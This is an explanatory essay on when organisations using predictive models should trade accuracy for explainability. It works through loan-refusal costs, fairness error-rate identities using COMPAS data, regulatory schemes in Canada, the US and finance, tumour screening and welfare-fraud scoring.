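Decisions based on predictions will be wrong in some individual cases. Suppose again that a repaid loan earns a lender €500 and a default costs it €5,000. Lending then pays only if an applicant's chance of repaying is above about 91%. If 100 applicants each have a 90% chance, the lender will refuse them all, although about 90 would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues call this accepting "inductive risk" and regard the choice of threshold as an ethical decision. An applicant can therefore object to the threshold as well as to the lender's estimate of their chance of repaying.

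The threshold for labelling a defendant high-risk depends heavily on how much worse it is to miss a future reoffender than to label someone high-risk wrongly. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that the first error costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as the second. At 2.6, a court would minimise expected costs by labelling everyone with more than a 28% chance of reoffending as high-risk. At 15, the threshold would be about 6%.

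A model's error rates are unequal if, for example, it wrongly refuses 16% of minority applicants and 6% of everyone else. Such a gap isn't necessarily unfair. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) counts only wrongful discrimination as unfairness, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

No gain in accuracy or money can justify unlawful discrimination. A lender that finds its model lowers people's scores because of their ethnicity has to change or withdraw the model. The law also determines when unequal error rates count as discrimination. Since July 2026, for example, an unintended gap in error rates no longer breaches Regulation B, though other laws may still forbid it. The only unfair outcomes an organisation can accept are therefore individual errors and whatever inequality between groups the law allows.

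### Why some inequality is unavoidable

The earlier example of two groups with different rates of reoffending follows from a general identity, which Chouldechova states as

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who will reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the model misses.
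- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who won't reoffend but whom the model labels high-risk.

The model correctly labels a share p × (1−FNR) of the whole group as likely to reoffend. If PPV is 0.8, there is one wrong label for every four right ones, so multiplying that share by (1−PPV)/PPV, or 0.25, gives the share of the group wrongly labeled as likely to reoffend. Dividing by 1−p gives the wrong labels as a share of the people who won't reoffend.

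Suppose two groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, and the model has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.25 in both. The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 18.75% in the first group and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 4.7% in the second. The court could lower the first group's rate to 4.7% while keeping PPV at 0.8, but the model would then identify only 19% of that group's reoffenders instead of 75%.

In the Florida data that ProPublica used to examine COMPAS, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If COMPAS had the same positive predictive value and false-negative rate for both groups, this difference alone would make the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly two, partly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against measuring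 fairness by equal false-positive rates. It points out that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between racial groups, so the same problem arises with gender.

The identity rules out exact equality, but groups can often come close. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, calculate what happens if an organisation tolerates differences of up to five percentage points. They find many possible models that keep FPR, FNR and PPV within that margin when base rates differ by less than about 20 points. For example, these two groups differ by no more than five points on any of the three measures:

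| | Base rate | PPV | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50% | 82% | 27% | 16.0% |
| Second group | 40% | 77% | 22% | 15.5% |

The 20-point guide is less dependable when the outcome is rare. On one Ukrainian school exam, the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and the researchers found no list of students, of any length, that met all three conditions. Their tests on real data also selected people whose outcomes were already known, so they show that a nearly equal selection exists, but a developer still has to find a model that makes it. Even so, an organisation with a gap of 16% to 6% can't simply blame mathematics and has to show that it looked for a better model.

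### A worked comparison

Suppose a lender makes 10,000 decisions a year and refuses 2,500 people. All its errors are wrongful refusals, and each uncorrected error costs the applicant €1,000. A black-box model makes 800 errors. The lender gives no reasons, and appeals correct 5% of the errors, so 760 remain and applicants lose €760,000. A readable model makes 900 errors, and explaining its decisions costs €50,000 in total. Which model is better depends on how many errors the explanations help to correct.

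| | Errors | Corrected | Remaining harm | Explanations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box, no reasons | 800 | 40 (5%) | €760,000 | €0 | €760,000 |
| Readable model, weak effect | 900 | 90 (10%) | €810,000 | €50,000 | €860,000 |
| Readable model, strong effect | 900 | 270 (30%) | €630,000 | €50,000 | €680,000 |

If c is the share of errors corrected, the readable model does better when

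€900,000 × (1 − c) + €50,000 < €760,000

which means that c must be above about 21%, or 190 of the 900 errors. That is a demanding target. If 30% of wrongly refused applicants appeal, 70% of those appeals must succeed.

Freiesleben and colleagues found that standard explanations rarely give an applicant grounds to overturn a decision unless the applicant can also show that the data were wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* adds that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find mistakes in data or calculation. For example, a letter about income won't reveal a wrongly recorded missed payment. In that paper, Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model, so an applicant who suspects the payment record could test it directly.

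The target also depends on the stakes. If the number of errors and the €50,000 cost of explanations stay the same, the required share changes as follows.

| Harm per error | Share of errors that reasons must correct |
|---|---|
| €100 | 71% |
| €1,000 | 21% |
| €10,000 | 16% |

If an error costs less than about €66, the explanations cost more than all the harm the black box causes. The share never falls below about 15.6%, however serious the errors are, because the readable model starts with 100 more errors than the black box.

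The lender could also keep the black box and spend the €50,000 on human reviewers. At €20 per half-hour review, as in the earlier cost calculation, that would cover all 2,500 refusals. The reviewers would have to correct only 90 of the 800 errors, about 11%, to justify the expense.

### What the total hides

Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants belong to a minority. The two models distribute their errors very differently.

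| | Minority applicants | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 320 of 2,000 (16%) | 480 of 8,000 (6%) |
| Readable model | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 700 of 8,000 (8.75%) |

Switching to the readable model would spare 120 minority applicants a wrongful refusal but wrongly refuse 220 others. If giving reasons led to the correction of 15% of its errors, its total cost would be €815,000, which is €55,000 more than the black box. The lender might still prefer it, and the two would rank equally if the lender treated a wrongful refusal of a minority applicant as about 1.4 times as bad as any other. One reason to give those refusals more weight is that other lenders with similar data may make the same mistake about the same people, who then can't borrow anywhere.

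Appeals can undo some of this equality. Suppose reasons help minority applicants correct only 10% of the readable model's errors, perhaps because fewer of them appeal, while other applicants correct 24%. The overall share of errors corrected would be close to the 21% target, but the gap between the groups' error rates would grow from 1.25 percentage points to 2.35.

The total also combines the harm to applicants who are wrongly refused with the lender's spending on explanations. The lender itself would save €50,000 by giving no reasons, even if giving them would have corrected half the errors.

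In FinRegLab's test, tools that searched through many alternative models found fairer ones without relying on explanations, so the lender should compare the best of those with these two models.

### When stopping is still right

Suppose that loan officers working without a model would make 1,200 errors and that appeals would correct 5% of them. That would leave 1,140 people wrongly refused, 380 more than with the black box. The harm would be €1.14 million, which is €380,000 more. The officers' working time would add to the cost.

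Stopping could still be right if people can correct human errors more easily. If applicants could phone the loan officer to sort out a missing document, and this fixed 37% of the errors, the human process would do as little harm as the black box. Claimants in Indiana lost this kind of help when the state automated its welfare decisions.

A model can also fail on a scale that separate human decisions seldom reach. Suppose a broken data feed could make the black box wrongly refuse 5,000 people before anyone noticed, at a cost of €5 million. If the annual chance of this is above 7.6%, the expected loss exceeds the €380,000 the model otherwise saves. The average number of errors in a normal year does not reflect this risk. A daily check on the refusal rate might reduce it enough to justify keeping the model.

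If the model discriminates unlawfully and the lender can't repair it, the lender has to withdraw it even though the loan officers make more mistakes. The same applies if the lender can't meet a legal duty to give accurate reasons while using the model. Making the consequences of an error milder isn't by itself a reason to drop a model, because it reduces the harm whether the model or a loan officer makes the decision.

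### Tests for a real decision

Few organisations have figures this exact, but five questions cover most of what the sums above measure: what the law requires, how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, whether anyone can check the reasons, and whether an audit or human review could serve the same purpose. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) recommends weighing the costs and benefits of explanations as part of the risk assessment for a high-risk system.

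The legal minimum comes first because it rules out some options. An American lender must give reasons for refusing credit even if those reasons would help correct only 2% of its errors.

Canada's federal government scores automated decision systems on harm and reversibility. Departments complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which as of May 2026 has 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The answers place a system on one of four levels. The 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes the effects of Level I decisions as often reversible and brief, and those of Level IV decisions as often irreversible and perpetual. At Level I, a department only has to publish a general explanation of common results. At higher levels it must explain each denial to the person affected, and at the highest levels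 a human must make the final decision.

Safeguards can lower a system's level. A system with 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, would be at Level III. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the system's risk score falls by 15%, which moves it to Level II and lightens the department's duties.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks, proposes a similar scale for finance in *Managing explanations* (2025). It suggests that supervisors could make developers justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, or grant a limited waiver to a model that falls slightly short on explainability but performs "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank using the model would add safeguards such as frequent testing and stronger human oversight. For high-impact uses, it would also have to be ready to withdraw the model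 quickly.

In the worked example, the black box is wrong in 8% of decisions and the readable model in 9%. If a bank tested each model on 10,000 separate cases, it could be fairly confident that the difference was real. With 1,000 cases each, the difference could easily be due to chance. Neither result alone would justify a waiver, because the overall error rates don't show the 16% error rate for minority applicants.

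An organisation deciding whether to give staff reasons for an AI's answer can ask whether staff could use them to verify it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Its example is a maze. If an AI says that there is a way through and draws the path, a person can check it in seconds. Even an accurate list of the features that influenced the AI would not help them do so.

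Fok and Weld compared the results of 29 experimental tasks. In all five where the explanation let people check the answer, people working with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three people did just as well with the AI when it gave no explanation. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so the pattern may be less clear than it looks. But it fits the experiments described earlier, in which reasons helped most when people could compare them with something.

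A valid path proves that there is a way through the maze, but finding a fault in one path doesn't rule out others. Similarly, proving a stated reason false doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong, since Ana might be ineligible on other grounds. Nothing on file could settle whether Ben is "high risk", because that is a forecast.

US federal policy on AI relies more on testing and review than on explanation. In an April 2025 memorandum, the Office of Management and Budget gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. These include testing the system before use, comparing its expected benefits with the existing process, monitoring it, and offering timely human review and a chance to appeal. They don't include explaining the decision to the person affected, although other laws may require that. Agencies must safely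 stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver and justifies it in writing.

This approach shifts the burden of proof. Huang and Grote point out that a person who contests a decision must find the error, whereas developers and the organisations that use a model must show that it is reliable. An audit can therefore protect people who would never appeal. But it can't replace an individual's chance to correct a wrong entry, so organisations will often need both for serious decisions.

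In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) accept Rudin's view that serious decisions justify extra work on readable models. But they object that developers could also spend that time explaining a black box, so a fair comparison gives both approaches the same resources. They suggest asking what expertise, tools, time and money are available, what the data are like, and how important performance and explainability are relative to each other. They compare each option with the present system, which may be a human, and count each month of delay as a loss.

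Suppose loan officers are making the decisions now, the black box is ready, and the readable model will take another year. The readable model would save €80,000 a year compared with the black box if giving reasons led to 30% of its errors being corrected. But waiting for it would cost €380,000, which would take almost five years to recover. Using the black box in the meantime avoids that loss, provided the lender does replace it. Crook and colleagues leave open how to weigh explainability against performance. They write for people developing new models, so they don't discuss abandoning the project.

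### Film recommendations and tumour detection

A bad film recommendation wastes a few minutes, and the viewer can choose something else. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022) cites interviews and diary studies in which users of media recommenders rarely wanted explanations, which could be more trouble to read than they were worth. A streaming service can accept some bad recommendations and judge the system by whether people enjoy what they watch.

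The people whose products a system ranks have more at stake. A small firm can lose much of its income if an online marketplace stops showing its goods. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) treats explanations of a Netflix suggestion as poor value, but describes EU rules that required marketplaces to tell business sellers the main factors affecting their ranking.

Experts disagree about whether explainability or performance should come first in medicine. Hamilton Mann, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, advises leaders to put explainability first when mistakes could do serious harm, and gives health care as an example. Crook and colleagues suggest that performance might take priority in medicine, and explainability in court.

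For tumour detection, Crook and colleagues have the better argument. Suppose 60 of 10,000 people screened have cancer, and a black box finds 57 of them while a readable model finds 54. With the readable model, three more people go home with a false all-clear. They have no refusal to contest and no cause to ask for an explanation, so explanations would correct almost none of these errors. A second reader and regular checks on missed cancers would help more.

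When the system reports a tumour, it should mark the place on the scan so that a radiologist can examine it. As in the Swedish screening trial, the diagnosis then depends on later tests, and nobody has to explain the network.

### Loan refusals and welfare fraud

A loan refusal is serious but usually less final, since the applicant can often reapply or try another lender. Applicants can easily check some of the reasons the law requires, such as a missed payment, and a lender that lists the data it used gives them a chance to correct errors. No one can check the forecast itself in advance, so the lender has to support it with audits of error rates by group. If a readable model is about as accurate on the lender's own cases, it is the better choice because its reasons will be exact. The lender will still have to accept some wrongful refusals, and should review the refusals closest to the threshold.

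Welfare-fraud scoring is the hardest of the four cases. People can't claim benefits from another state, and a wrongful accusation can lead to debts and evictions that a later apology doesn't undo. Full explanations could also help fraudsters avoid detection.

Fraud is also rare. If 3% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, as Amsterdam's Participation Council argued, there are 300 fraudulent claims and 9,700 honest ones. A model that catches 75% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones will flag 225 fraudulent claims and 970 honest ones, so about four in five flagged claims will be honest.

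Random checks would do worse, because investigating 1,195 claims at random would find about 36 frauds and trouble 1,159 honest people. The model is therefore defensible if a flag leads only to a polite request for a missing document and a caseworker makes every other decision on evidence she can state, but not if a flag alone stops someone's payments. The office would then harm four honest people for every fraud it caught, and some of those people couldn't recover.

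An agency can't know whether its model will reach such figures, so it should run a small pilot and decide in advance what result would end it. Amsterdam stopped after its pilot, but it could have done so sooner and for less money if it had treated the Participation Council's objection to scoring every applicant as one of the tests.

### Putting a price on a right

People who believe in a right to reasons will object to these calculations, because a right should not disappear when it becomes slightly less useful. In the worked example, applicants get reasons if those would correct 22% of the errors but not if they would correct 20%. The calculation also gives no value to reasons for applicants the lender correctly refused, although they too need to plan and to know whether an appeal makes sense.

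The lender could also assign a value to the explanations it gives people it correctly refuses. If the readable model refuses 2,500 people, 1,600 of them correctly, and each explanation to those 1,600 is worth €50 to its recipient, the total benefit is €80,000. The share of errors that explanations must correct then falls from 21% to 12%. But this doesn't answer the objection, because it only assigns a monetary value to one more benefit.

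A better reply is that other people have claims too. The readable model wrongly refuses 100 more applicants before any appeals, and they are harmed whether or not we count them. Legal systems already give people more procedural rights when more is at stake. A court hears more evidence about a prison sentence than about a parking fine, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's definition of procedural fairness states that the law requires more of it for more significant decisions.

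This reply justifies giving shorter or simpler reasons in minor cases, but not giving none in serious ones. An organisation can respect that limit by considering only options that let anyone refused something important get a reason they can check. It can still use the black box if a loan officer decides disputed cases afresh and explains the results. If 500 of the 2,500 refused applicants asked for this, it would cost €10,000, and correcting ten more wrongful refusals would cover it.

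Whoever does the calculation also chooses the assumed harm, here €1,000, so a lender that wants to avoid giving reasons can assume that errors do little harm. OMB requires someone who didn't work on the system to review an agency's assessment, and the official who accepts the risk to sign it. Publishing the assumed harm would add another check, because a person who lost a home over a wrongful refusal could then point out that €1,000 is far too low.
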